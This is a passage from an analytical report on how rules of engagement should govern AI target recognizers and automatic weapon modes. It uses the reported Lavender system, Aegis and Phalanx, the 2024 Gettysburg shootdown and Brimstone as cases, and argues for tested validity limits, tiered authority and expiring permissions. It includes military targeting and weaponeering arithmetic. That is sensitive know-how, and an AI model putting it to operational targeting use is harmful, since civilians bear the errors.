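2. It picks model rules from the menu and fills in blanks marked "SPECIFY" with an area, a weapon or an enemy group.
3. It decides which rules a higher commander will retain. Nobody may use a retained rule until that commander activates it.
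4. It checks the rules against the tasks, so that no task lacks the permission it needs.
5. A government, or the governing body of an organization such as the UN, approves the rules.
6. The staff publish them with the operation order and summarize them on cards for soldiers.

The cell does not include a tester, and the fourth step compares the rules with the tasks, not with what the equipment can do. A validity limit could still enter at the second step if someone in the cell knew of it. In American practice, that person might be the military lawyer, who is the operations staff's principal assistant in drafting ROE. The *Operational Law Handbook* tells military lawyers to learn the capabilities and constraints of weapons.

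The limit fits naturally among the model rules on identification. One requires a soldier to see the target. Another requires sight plus a chosen number of other means, from a list that includes an IFF reply, thermal imaging, ordinary video and flight path. A third forbids the use of information from a named source, so a cell could use it to bar the launcher recognizer's output over built-up areas. The list dates from 2009 and doesn't mention recognizers. Because it counts thermal imaging and video as separate means, a crew could satisfy a two-means rule with two images that the same program had mislabeled.

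The last step is the soldier's card, and Cole and colleagues' model card for armed conflict leaves out the identification rule. It covers self-defense, warnings, aimed shots, the area of operations, the forces that soldiers may attack and the duty to minimize harm to civilians, but not how to identify a target. Cards are meant to be short and don't replace training, so soldiers have to learn the requirement through training or the mission order.

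The two handbooks also differ on actions that the ROE don't address. Under Cole and colleagues' approach, a commander may take such actions only in self-defense. American commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it, so they may use an untested recognizer by default. They can correct this quickly, because the American system delegates only restrictive measures to subordinate commanders. A brigade commander who learned that the recognizer fails in towns could forbid its use there the same day, but would have to report the change upward if it tightened rules that the Secretary of Defense had approved.

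No such measure limits an American commander's right to defend the unit. The battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 fired in self-defense, so a restriction on attacks made to accomplish the mission would not have stopped it.

### Why ROE give yes-or-no answers

Cole and colleagues include a model targeting checklist of ten yes-or-no questions, which leads either to "do not attack" or to permission to attack. The questions include whether the attacker has authority, whether the object is on a no-strike list, and whether it contributes to enemy military action. None is about how certain the identification is, and a timber truck that everyone takes for a launcher would pass. Their sample table for coalitions similarly lists what each country's forces may do as "YES" or "NO", with a few footnotes such as "Only with permission from higher authority".

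There are good reasons for this form. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* recalls the order supposedly given at Bunker Hill in 1775, "Don't shoot until you see the whites of their eyes". The commander presumably cared about the range at which a musket was likely to hit. His men could not measure that range, so the order gave them a visible sign that each man could judge for himself.

Under many American ROE, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, soldiers may attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for a hostile act. The decision to attack then depends on judging whether a person or vehicle belongs to that force, and a recognizer supplies that judgment.

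### The same rule in two places

The launcher recognizer's precision, the share of its "launcher" calls that were right, fell as launchers became rarer. A rule that relies on such a model reads the same wherever the unit goes. Suppose that a model detects 95% of targets and has a false alarm rate of 2%. A unit's rule is "engage what the system classifies as hostile". In one area half of the objects in view are targets, and in another only one in a hundred is. For every 10,000 objects the model produces these results:

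| | Half are targets | One in a hundred is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct "target" calls | 4,750 | 95 |
| False "target" calls | 100 | 198 |
| Share of "target" calls that are right | 98% | 32% |

In the second area, a unit that obeys the rule will hit about two wrong objects for every right one. Patriot crews in 2003 faced far rarer targets, with about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

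A drafter can find the number of correct "target" calls for each false one by dividing the detection rate by the false alarm rate, which gives 47.5, and multiplying by the ratio of targets to non-targets. In the second area that ratio is 1 to 99, so there are 0.48 correct calls for each false one. If a commander wants nine in ten "target" calls to be right, targets must make up about 16% of the objects in view. At 5%, only 71% of the calls would be right. The rule's validity limit therefore includes the condition that at least a sixth of the vehicles are hostile.

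### The reported authorization of Lavender

A press investigation describes a commander's permission that followed directly from an accuracy figure. Lavender, an Israeli military intelligence system, ranked Gaza's entire population by how likely each person was to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. Although it doesn't look for objects in sensor images, it is still a targeting model because it assigns people in a dataset to a class. The makeup of the population and people's habits affect it, rather than camera angle and weather.

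*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published in +972 Magazine, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who, Dawn reported, had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets in the war. According to its account of the second or third week of the war, which iSideWith reposted, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found the system 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then authorized sweeping use of Lavender, which had until then been an auxiliary tool.

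The sources told Abraham that officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had marked someone. According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), officers usually spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In its response to the article, quoted in the AI Incident Database, it rejected the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes" and said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each identification. According to GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the military gave a fuller explanation in June 2024. It called Lavender a database for organizing and cross-referencing intelligence, denied that its data tools generate strike orders, and stressed that a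 person's inclusion did not by itself make an attack lawful.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing what its rules required and the officers were describing what they did. A 20-second check could satisfy a rule that requires an independent examination but sets no minimum for it.

### How much of the account others have confirmed

Nobody disputes that the system exists, that it helped to produce names and that a person approved each target. The reported check of several hundred names and the reported 20-second reviews are less certain. The Guardian also ran the story, but according to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper, so both reports rest on the same testimony.

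A New York Times investigation found that after the October 2023 attack, mid-ranking officers gained the power to order strikes on any Hamas fighter, however junior, and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, according to a summary in Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026). Two of Abraham's sources had alleged a limit of 15 or 20. The newspaper's findings support the claim that permissions became much wider, but they don't confirm that a sample was the reason.

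Later work has added analysis and testimony, but no public audit. In the 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their paper on Lavender, which relies on press investigations, including some by the Associated Press. Abraham's 2026 documentary "Naza", made with Rachel Szor, presents soldiers' accounts. In October 2026, GreatReporter still described the one-in-ten error rate as unaudited. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded during the war's first year that outsiders could not fully judge the claims without access to the systems, and they still cannot. Claims that Israel used the same systems over Iran in March 2026 are weaker still. Common Dreams quotes an analyst who inferred this from the bombing of a place called "Police Park".

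The account of the sample is therefore only a plausible report from anonymous officers with direct experience. It matters here because it describes in unusual detail how a test figure could become a permission.

### What a 90% sample would have measured

If the report is right, the staff measured Lavender's precision, which an officer needs to know when deciding whether to trust a name. The sample was also large enough, since with 300 names, chance alone would leave the true figure between about 87% and 93%.

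An accuracy rate measured at one threshold may not hold at a lower one. Woodcock explains that Lavender gives each person a score from 1 to 100 and that the military sets a threshold above which people become targets. Rehak says that staff lowered the threshold when they had aircraft available but had run out of names. Suppose, with invented figures, that 9,000 of the 10,000 people with the highest scores are militants, and that a lower threshold adds another 10,000 people, of whom 5,000 are militants. A sample from the first group would still show 90% accuracy, but half of the new names would be wrong.

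People's behavior changed too. GreatReporter reports that Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications in 2024 and found methods that could link people to armed groups through shared chat groups or repeated changes of phone or address. Human Rights Watch cautioned that it could not see Lavender's exact inputs. But if changes of address did raise a score, a figure from the second week of the war would have become unreliable as families repeatedly fled their homes, which changed the background in the sense used for the launcher recognizer.

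The staff also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is not quite the legal test. Cole and colleagues write that in a conflict between a state and an armed group, forces may attack only fighters, civilians who directly take part in hostilities, and military objectives. Hamas also ran Gaza's civil government, so a ministry clerk could have been affiliated with it without being any of these. The published accounts don't establish how the staff treated such people.

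Even a sound average doesn't verify that a particular person is a military target. Bruun and colleagues explain that international law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify its target, and to suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be a military one. What is feasible depends on time and resources, so lawyers can argue over how long a check must take. A check that could not have found the likely mistakes is harder to defend. At 90% accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 people marked would be marked wrongly. Confirming that each target was male would raise the accuracy to about 95% if half of those 100 were women, but would achieve almost nothing if nearly all of them were men.

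### The case for simple rules

Critics of Lavender's reported use tend to want more conditions on such permissions, but commanders have strong reasons to resist them. A soldier at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide whether to fire, and he can be killed while working through a rule with four exceptions. After a truck bomb killed 241 Americans in Beirut in 1983, a Defense Department commission concluded that the rules of engagement had contributed to a mindset that left the force less ready for the attack.

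Probabilities would not help that soldier, because he doesn't know what share of the vehicles around him are hostile. Two crews who were told "71%" might do opposite things. Soldiers can practice a yes-or-no rule in training, investigators can establish afterward whether somebody broke it, and allies can compare such rules in a table. Carswell points out in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* that treaties do not translate easily into coherent guidance and ROE. Drafters would find the job even harder if they also had to include test results that change with each software version.

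Delay causes problems at headquarters too. Amy Neustein defends Lavender on this ground in an opinion article that Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarizes. Israel was under pressure to recover more than 240 hostages and to finish quickly, she argues, and relying on manual checks alone might have pushed it toward less precise methods. She adds that people make biased decisions too. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, believes that automatic recognition can significantly reduce misidentification because software doesn't suffer from stress, hunger or lack of sleep. Neither gives error rates for people and software doing the same task, which the comparison needs.

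The argument that there is too little time to check each name is strong for the soldier but weaker for the office that compiles the list. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, or 18 to 19 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. That is a heavy burden in a war, but a large intelligence service could manage it, especially if it started with the people it meant to attack first.

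The argument for simple orders also applies only to the wording that reaches the crew. The Bunker Hill order could be simple because someone had already considered what muskets could do. A staff can likewise do the arithmetic on hostile vehicles beforehand, then give the crew permission east of the road and tell them to ask first west of it.

### Tiers, second sources and permissions that lapse

Dividing the map this way in effect gives each tier its own permission. For the model with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false alarm rate, and a commander who wants nine in ten calls to be right, the tiers might be as follows.

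| Where the unit is | What it may do with a "target" call |
|---|---|
| Tested conditions, at least 16% of objects expected to be targets | Accept it as identification and go on to the other checks |
| Tested conditions, fewer targets expected | Obtain confirmation from a different kind of source |
| Untested conditions | Use it only as a reason to look, and identify the target by other means |

Intelligence officers would have to estimate the share of targets, and they may be badly wrong. If they expect 16% and the true share is 5%, almost three calls in ten will be false in the tier with the fewest checks. A cautious staff would set the boundary for that tier well above 16%. They would also need to resist pressure to move a district into it because the campaign is going slowly.

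In the middle tier, where one object in a hundred is a target, confirmation from a second source helps a great deal. The independent source in the example of the two allies confirmed 90% of real targets and 10% of other objects. Requiring its confirmation reduces the 95 correct and 198 false calls to about 86 and 20, so 81% of the remaining calls are right, which is still below the commander's standard.

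Outside the tested conditions, the same requirement can be nearly useless. The model might do no better than chance there, leaving identification to the second source alone. Applied to all 10,000 objects, that source would confirm 90 targets and 990 other objects, so only 8% of its confirmations would be correct. A rule for untested conditions should therefore name a source that is good enough by itself, such as a scout who can see the launch tubes, rather than just require confirmation from "a second source".

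Tiers become outdated, as the Lavender sample would have, so a permission also needs to expire. It could lapse on a fixed date, or as soon as the software version or the threshold changes or a large part of the population moves. Existing ROE already let a commander activate a retained rule for a set period, area or mission. When the permission lapses, the unit drops to the stricter tier but keeps its right of self-defense, so it can still respond to an attack. The burden of retesting should fall on whoever wants the wider permission back, because that person has a reason to get the test done.

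Regular samples can show when to end a permission early. Suppose that reviewers check 200 names a week and suspend the permission if 170 or fewer are correct. If accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, they will detect the decline in the first week about 97% of the time. If accuracy is still 90%, they will suspend the permission needlessly in about 2% of weeks. Sampling takes much less time than checking every name for half an hour, but it protects only against a general decline in accuracy, not the one person in ten whom the system has wrongly marked.

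The reviewers must also judge each name before a strike, without seeing its score, and preferably from intelligence that the model did not use. Records made after a strike may be useless for checking the model's accuracy. According to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a strongly partisan Turkish report, +972 found that the military recorded as a terrorist everyone whom the algorithm had marked and a strike had killed. If that is true, the records would never show an error, and a permission that depended on them would never lapse.

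## Automatic engagement modes on Aegis and Phalanx: who may switch them on, and when

A warship's crew can authorize the combat system to fire by entering the criteria for a threat beforehand. The system then reacts to any object that meets them. The crew doesn't have to remember the criteria, because the computer checks everything on the radar against them. But leaving the criteria unchanged becomes dangerous if the equipment that supplies the computer's data breaks down. Aegis and Phalanx, two US Navy systems with such modes, have served for decades and apply rules that people wrote. A learned recognizer that replaced those rules would depend on much of the same equipment.

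### Preset rules in Aegis

Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and weapons, and covers the sequence from detecting an object to attacking it. The crew chooses how much of that sequence to automate. In a manual mode, people take or order each step. In a semiautomatic mode, the computer prepares the engagement and a person orders the launch. In an automatic mode, as on Patriot, the computer both prepares the engagement and launches the weapon.

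Sailors call the preset rules doctrine statements. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the manuals of ships' combat systems, refers to a function through which crews enter doctrine by hand to select the system's automated reactions to threats and surroundings. An invented doctrine statement might read:

*If an object is within 25 km, flies below 100 m at more than 200 m/s, approaches from between north-east and south-east, and has not answered an IFF query, fire two missiles at it.*

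The speed and height define a type of target, and the range and direction define an area of sky. To protect returning aircraft, a planner could route them in from the west, where this statement never applies.

### Expected threats and tested limits

The numbers in such a statement could come from what the enemy is expected to fire or from tests of what the system can do. Speed and height presumably come mostly from intelligence about enemy missiles. Test results would lead to different restrictions. For example, if trials had shown that the radar produces false tracks near a mountainous coast, the crew could exclude that direction from automatic fire.

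The Navy has at least planned a way for the second kind of information to reach a ship. The U.S. Department of Defense specification requires one volume of the combat system manual to help crews develop their ship's doctrine by covering the system's capabilities and limitations in manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes. For air defense, writers must treat each group of threats separately, in clear and in cluttered surroundings, and explain how the system matches weapons to threats when equipment has failed. Few of the documents described so far present stated limits so directly to the person who writes the rule.

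A specification shows only what a manual should contain, and these requirements don't require writers to distinguish measured limitations from engineers' estimates. Navies also keep their actual doctrine statements secret, so outsiders can't tell how often a test result has changed one.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that the military certify autonomous weapons before awarding contracts, so that it and Congress have evidence of where a system can be trusted and where it is likely to fail. Certification would help with design limits but not with equipment that breaks at sea, and the condition "has not answered an IFF query" is especially sensitive to such breakdowns.

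The condition rests on an old principle, explained in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), that an aircraft must prove itself friendly or it will almost certainly be judged hostile and attacked. The principle assumes that the ship can receive the proof.

Suppose, with invented figures, that friendly aircraft answer 98% of queries when everything works, and missiles answer none. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft (1 ÷ 0.02). If a fault aboard the ship loses half of all replies, friendly aircraft appear silent 51% of the time, and a missing reply is only about twice as likely from a missile. If four friendly aircraft met all the other criteria during one evening, the fault would raise the expected number that met the whole doctrine statement from 0.08 to about two, even though the statement had not changed.

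A crew could add a condition about its own equipment. Requiring one recent reply from a known friendly aircraft would be too weak, because a system that loses half its replies would still receive at least one reply to five queries about 97% of the time. Requiring replies to at least nine of the last ten queries is much better, because a working system would pass about 98% of the time and the faulty one about 1%. These figures assume that each query succeeds or fails independently, but an intermittent fault may disappear for ten queries and then return.

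### Phalanx and the time available

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it entered service in 1980 and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. In automatic mode, it searches for and detects targets, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, without input from an operator. The crew's most important decision is therefore whether to switch that mode on.

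The reason is that an incoming missile leaves a captain no time to ask an admiral for permission. A radar 20 m above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 m from a distance of about 4.12 × (√20 + √5) km, or 28 km. The missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds at 300 m/s and 31 seconds at 900 m/s. If a gun does not fire until the missile is 2 km away, the crew has about seven seconds left at the slower speed and two at the faster. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi fire in the Red Sea had left sailors only seconds to make decisions.

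An operator who is only watching may add little. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) compares human-machine teams to a centaur, in which the human directs the machine, and a minotaur, in which the machine directs the human. Deveraux concludes that people have substantial responsibilities before they activate a defensive system and a minimal role afterward, which fits Hawley's doubts about Patriot crews.

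Defensive systems cause less controversy than weapons that search for targets, despite incidents that have killed friendly forces and civilians. Sari points out that navies have used these systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in settings where civilians are mostly absent. But a ship escorting an aircraft carrier has friendly jets around it for much of the day, and some descend toward the carrier just as an anti-ship missile might.

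### Orders about when to fire

The mode determines what the machine may do without a further command. A weapons control status determines how sure the crew must be about an object before it fires. Air defenders use three:

- weapons free: fire at anything not positively identified as friendly
- weapons tight: fire only at objects positively identified as hostile
- weapons hold: fire only in self-defense or on a specific order

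Crews may fire on an unidentified aircraft under the weapons control status "free" but not under "tight". A broken IFF receiver makes friendly aircraft look unidentified, so it is most dangerous under "free". "Tight" does not protect a friendly aircraft that the crew mislabels as a missile. All three weapons control statuses allow self-defense.

These orders also depend on everyone understanding the situation the same way. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* recounts a US Navy exercise in October 1992. The tactical action officer, who directs a ship's weapons, gave the order "free and take" as part of the exercise. One operator relayed it to another, who pressed the button authorizing fire, selected two missiles and launched them. Roughly 100 seconds passed between the order and the launch, so the crew had time to ask whether the order was real. The officer and the operators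 understood the words differently, as happened with the order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready".

Engagement authority determines who may give such an order. Navy culture favors the captain. *Fighting Doctrine*, an undated US Navy training slide, tells surface ships to take the tactical initiative and inform superiors of the results. According to its notes, earlier guidance put more emphasis on keeping superiors informed along the way. This approach is sensible for a ship under attack, but a superior who hears only the results can't warn the captain beforehand about a limit the captain doesn't know about.

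### The Gettysburg shootdown

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The captain decided to fire, so this was not an automatic engagement, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's redacted investigation. Published accounts of the investigation name neither the Aegis mode nor the weapons control status. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary, claims that ships were to engage anything not positively identified as friendly that night. That would amount to weapons free, but the Navy's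 published summary doesn't confirm the claim.

The ship had two electronic ways to recognize friendly aircraft, and both had been failing. IFF replies appeared late or not at all, or did not match the tracks from other ships. Link 16, the data network on which aircraft report their own positions, had worsened noticeably over several weeks. It went down for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The cruiser's main radar also had reduced coverage until shortly before the launches because a helicopter was landing.

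People on the ship had seen these faults, but not everyone who needed to know about them did. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators didn't know the IFF was malfunctioning. They saw the jets as unknown contacts. Observers on the cruiser also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone who believed this and thought the IFF was working would almost certainly take an unknown object near the carrier for a threat.

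It is less clear whether the captain knew the IFF had failed when he fired. The investigators wrote that he could have understood and made up for the deficiencies in equipment and training, which doesn't establish that he knew. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also found that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. He had been surprised to learn that jets returning from the strike would now defend the group against drones, and had called his superiors to object.

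Higher headquarters also knew of some of the ship's problems. TWZ reports that the crew did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, but according to Business Insider, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment, including in how it identified and tracked objects. The fleet commander, Vice Adm. George Wikoff, later accepted that he had failed to assess the total risk from the strike group's equipment and proficiency. After the incident, the Navy found that the IFF problem extended beyond one cruiser, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

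U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, too little cohesion and a crew that didn't challenge mistakes forcefully enough. These causes were real. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had no part in planning that day's attack. But the summary leaves out the equipment, so someone who read nothing else would conclude that better teamwork was the whole remedy.

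Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigators also faulted people for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The two explanations are closely connected, because a crew that doesn't know its IFF is broken has little reason to rely on it less. Someone could have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air, and the answer would not have depended on either system.

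### Tying authority to conditions

Deveraux argues that the power to release autonomous weapons should vary by theater and type of weapon. A joint task force or division might control the most controversial ones, which operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or battalions control others. Deveraux warns that keeping the power at too high a level would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that units seldom get to use. Deveraux also proposes training and certifying the people who plan these missions, and considers a legal plan by a certified staff to be sufficient human judgment.

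None of this depends on whether anyone has tested the weapon in the current conditions. A certified staff can make a careful plan that relies on a broken receiver. The level of command required to authorize automatic fire could instead depend on the conditions, as in this hypothetical scheme for a ship's missiles.

| Situation | Who may authorize automatic fire |
|---|---|
| Tested threats and surroundings, with IFF and data link passing their checks | The ship's captain |
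| Any of these conditions not met | The strike group commander, for a stated sector and period |
| Conditions not met and headquarters out of reach | The captain, but only as far as the strike group commander has permitted in advance |

The strike group commander can change the conditions by moving the aircraft's return route, sending another ship to watch that sector, or making a repair urgent, but doesn't know the error rate in untested conditions any better than the captain does. The scheme also requires a captain who wants the permission to report the fault to the commander. On the Truman deployment, that report might have been more useful than the admiral's judgment.

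It also gives captains a reason not to report a faulty IFF, because they would lose authority in the middle of a campaign. The check therefore has to run automatically and send its result to headquarters. More than 30 surface warships had taken part in these operations, and if a fault common to the whole fleet made most of them fail the check, headquarters would probably issue a standing waiver. That would be acceptable if the waiver came with a safeguard, such as a return corridor where no ship may fire automatically.

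Even a well-run scheme might not have saved the F/A-18, because the scheme restricts automatic modes and a person ordered that shot. To cover such a case, the rule would also have to require a second kind of evidence before a captain fires on an unidentified object while the IFF is failing, except in self-defense. That exception would often apply, because a captain who believes a missile is coming is acting in self-defense. The system should therefore show the failed check next to the object on the captain's screen, where it can affect that belief.

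Sari argues that permission in advance can't settle everything, because nobody can fully meet the legal duty to verify a target when switching the weapon on. The duty concerns the object the weapon will actually attack, and Sari divides it into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and singling out the actual object. Sari contrasts this view with a suggestion by the International Committee of the Red Cross that operators must complete verification before launch.

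The state of the IFF matters on either view. A captain can decide at six in the evening that sea-skimming missiles are lawful targets and check that the equipment works, but if it has failed by two in the morning, the reliability assessment is out of date. On the Red Cross view, the captain would presumably need criteria so narrow that only a lawful target could meet them, and failure to answer an IFF query would be a poor criterion.

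### Seconds to decide, and no contact

The short timelines are a reason not to require higher approval for each shot, but commanders can usually authorize a mode hours ahead. It is harder to decide what to do when a check fails during an attack. Switching off automatic fire everywhere could let a missile through, but leaving it on everywhere could kill the crew of a returning aircraft. A ship could keep automatic fire on in directions where missiles are expected and friendly aircraft are not, and require a person's order to fire into the return corridor. This works only if the planners have kept that corridor away from the directions where missiles are expected.

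Deveraux argues that a force in danger of being overrun needs less certainty about its targets. The threat in the Red Sea was serious, as the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. But an emergency has to end at some point, and Business Insider reports apparent confusion aboard Gettysburg over whether the threat was over. Any wider permission granted during an attack should lapse after, say, 15 minutes unless the captain renews it, so that somebody has to check whether missiles are still coming.

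A ship needs instructions agreed beforehand in case it loses communications. Deveraux's planning checklist includes how long a weapon may operate without human contact. Under Directive 3000.09, as Deveraux reads it, a weapon that needs new guidance and can't obtain it must return to base or destroy itself. A drone can do that, but a cruiser under attack has to keep defending itself. If Link 16 fails and voice radio still works, the captain can ask for the wider permission by voice. If both fail, the advance permission applies. The strike group commander should have written it for that situation and instructed aircraft in advance to stay out of the sector until contact returns.

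Many more people can have the right to stop fire than the right to open it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes investigators' finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators also thought the group's admiral should have stopped the second shot, though the two launches came within about a minute of each other, which left little time to react. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the screen had shown a missile. Even then, the officer in charge of the group's watch did not order a hold or cease-fire for almost five minutes.

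A mistaken halt during a real attack could lead to the loss of a ship, so crews would need to practice both giving the order and canceling it. Still, a person needs to know only that one track is probably friendly to call a halt, while the captain needs to know that the equipment that produces all the tracks is working before opening fire.

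## Mission planning, search areas and time limits: the case of Brimstone

A ship's captain can withdraw permission for automatic fire when the identification friend or foe (IFF) system fails, but a crew that launches a missile to find its own target may have no later chance to intervene. The plan therefore has to provide most of the control. Military orders already specify where and when a unit may fire, and software can load those limits into a weapon. Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft fire at tanks and other armored vehicles, shows how such limits can substitute for knowing how well a weapon distinguishes targets from other vehicles.

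### Control measures that orders already contain

Before an attack, staff choose among several kinds of control measure.

- A kill box is an area in which aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination with the headquarters responsible for it.
- A restricted operations zone reserves airspace for one activity, such as drone flights, and keeps other aircraft out.
- A no-fire area is a place into which nobody may fire without the approval of the headquarters that set it.
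- A no-strike list names objects that law or policy protects, such as hospitals.
- A time window sets the hours during which a permission or a ban applies.

These measures mainly prevent forces from hitting each other or protected places. A pilot in a kill box can attack without calling for clearance but still has to identify the target. None of the measures depends on whether anyone has tested a recognizer over the ground they cover.

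In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, notes that the US military already enters some of these boundaries into digital systems such as AFATDS, its artillery planning network, to guard against accidental attacks on protected places. Miller suggests that an autonomous weapon with access to the same data would give a commander some of the control that the law requires.

Planning software can store a search area as a list of corner coordinates and a time window as a start and an end, which the weapon compares with its position and clock. The invented launcher recognizer's camera works at up to 5 km and at angles as shallow as 30 degrees below the horizontal, so a weapon at the edge of its area could see a launcher 4.3 km outside it. The software should therefore check the object's position as well as the weapon's. If jamming can cause an error of 300 m in the weapon's measured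 position, the planner should draw the area 300 m inside the true boundary.

### What Brimstone's search area stands in for

Brimstone's original radar seeker looks for armored vehicles within an area that people set before launch. The crew doesn't pick the individual vehicle. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat this as the core problem with autonomous weapons. The weapon's surroundings trigger the attack, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

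The person planning the attack would normally choose the search area using reports of where enemy tanks are and where friendly troops are not. The choice therefore relies on a belief about what is inside the area. Ahead of an advancing tank division, most large metal objects may well be military vehicles. A radar that confuses tanks with bulldozers would do little harm there, because few bulldozers would be present. The same radar, with the same error rates, could be dangerous over a town with a building site.

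A later version of Brimstone added laser guidance. A person marks the target with a laser beam, and the missile homes on the reflected light. Laser guidance suits ROE that require a person to identify every target, a requirement the radar-only mode can't meet.

Suppose a government writes that rule for a war in which fighters drive pickup trucks among civilians, and its staff have no figure for how often the radar would select the wrong vehicle. The rule forbids the radar-only mode everywhere, including on a desert track where the only vehicle for 20 km is a tank. It is crude, but crews can follow it without test data, and it won't become outdated when traffic changes. A finer rule might permit the radar mode wherever surveillance has shown no civilian vehicles for the past hour. To write and apply that rule, the government would need tests showing which civilian vehicles the radar could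 misidentify as targets, and enough drones to watch the roads. A force that has neither is probably right to choose the crude rule, but it should record that it did so for lack of data, so that others know a test could justify relaxing it.

The laser mode also has limits. Somebody must see the target and keep the beam on it, and dust and cloud weaken laser light much more than they weaken radar. That person can also misidentify the vehicle. If a force has never measured how often its crews do this, switching to the laser mode replaces one unknown error rate with another.

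### One box on one afternoon

Suppose a loitering weapon, which can circle for hours while it searches, carries the launcher recognizer and attacks the first object the recognizer classifies as a launcher. An order permits it to search a 10 km by 10 km box from 11:00 to 19:00. The box contains farmland, an unpaved road and one launcher. The recognizer detects 92% of launchers and misclassifies 3% of other vehicles as launchers. The percentages in the table come from the searching-munition formula used for weaponeering.

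| Time and conditions | Permitted by the order? | Within the written validity limit? | Attacks the launcher | Attacks something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00, clear air, two other vehicles in the box | Yes | Yes | 89% | 3% |
| 14:00, blowing dust | Yes | Yes, by omission | No figure | No figure |
| 16:00, clear air, 100 refugee vehicles | Yes | No | 29% | 70% |
| 18:30, dusk | Yes | Yes, by omission | No figure | No figure |

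The order permits the search all afternoon, though by 16:00 the weapon is more than twice as likely to attack a refugee's vehicle as the launcher. That estimate assumes the false alarm rate stays at 3% in dense traffic, which nobody has tested. If the rate doubled to 6%, the chance of hitting the launcher would fall to 15%.

The limit was written in a way that leaves out dust and dusk. Its weather entry excludes only rain, snow and fog, and it has no entry for time of day. An infrared camera shows differences in temperature, and around dusk a sun-warmed vehicle can cool to the same temperature as the ground and fade into it. The testers may have flown only around midday in clear air without thinking to record either fact. An entry such as "visibility above 8 km, between 10:00 and 16:00" would have ruled out dust, smoke and dusk even if the writer had never thought of them.

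The box is also too narrow in one sense, because the order forbids a search of the farmland just beyond its edge, even though that land satisfies the validity limit equally well at noon.

### What smaller boxes and shorter windows achieve

Even a box that doesn't follow the validity limit can reduce harm, because a smaller area contains fewer objects to mistake for a target. If the staff know which quarter of the box holds the launcher, they can confine the weapon to that quarter, which contains 25 of the refugees' vehicles if these are spread evenly. The chance of hitting the launcher then rises from 29% to 65%, and the chance of hitting something else falls from 70% to 31%, even though the recognizer is no more accurate.

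The gain depends on good intelligence. If the staff pick a quarter of the search area at random, there is a three in four chance that it contains no launcher. Overall, the weapon then hits the launcher only 16% of the time and something else 47% of the time. Both rates are lower than with the full search area.

A short search window helps because information about the area goes out of date. A vehicle at 40 km/h crosses the box in 15 minutes, so in principle a new set of vehicles could fill the road 32 times during the eight-hour search. Suppose that refugees have a one in ten chance of arriving in any hour. The chance that they arrive during the search is then 57% over eight hours, 3.5% over 20 minutes and about 0.2% over one minute. A missile that flies for a minute is therefore much less exposed to such changes than a weapon that loiters for eight hours, even when both have the same box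 and recognizer.

The entries in a validity limit differ in how well a map or a clock can represent them.

| Captured by | Operating conditions |
|---|---|
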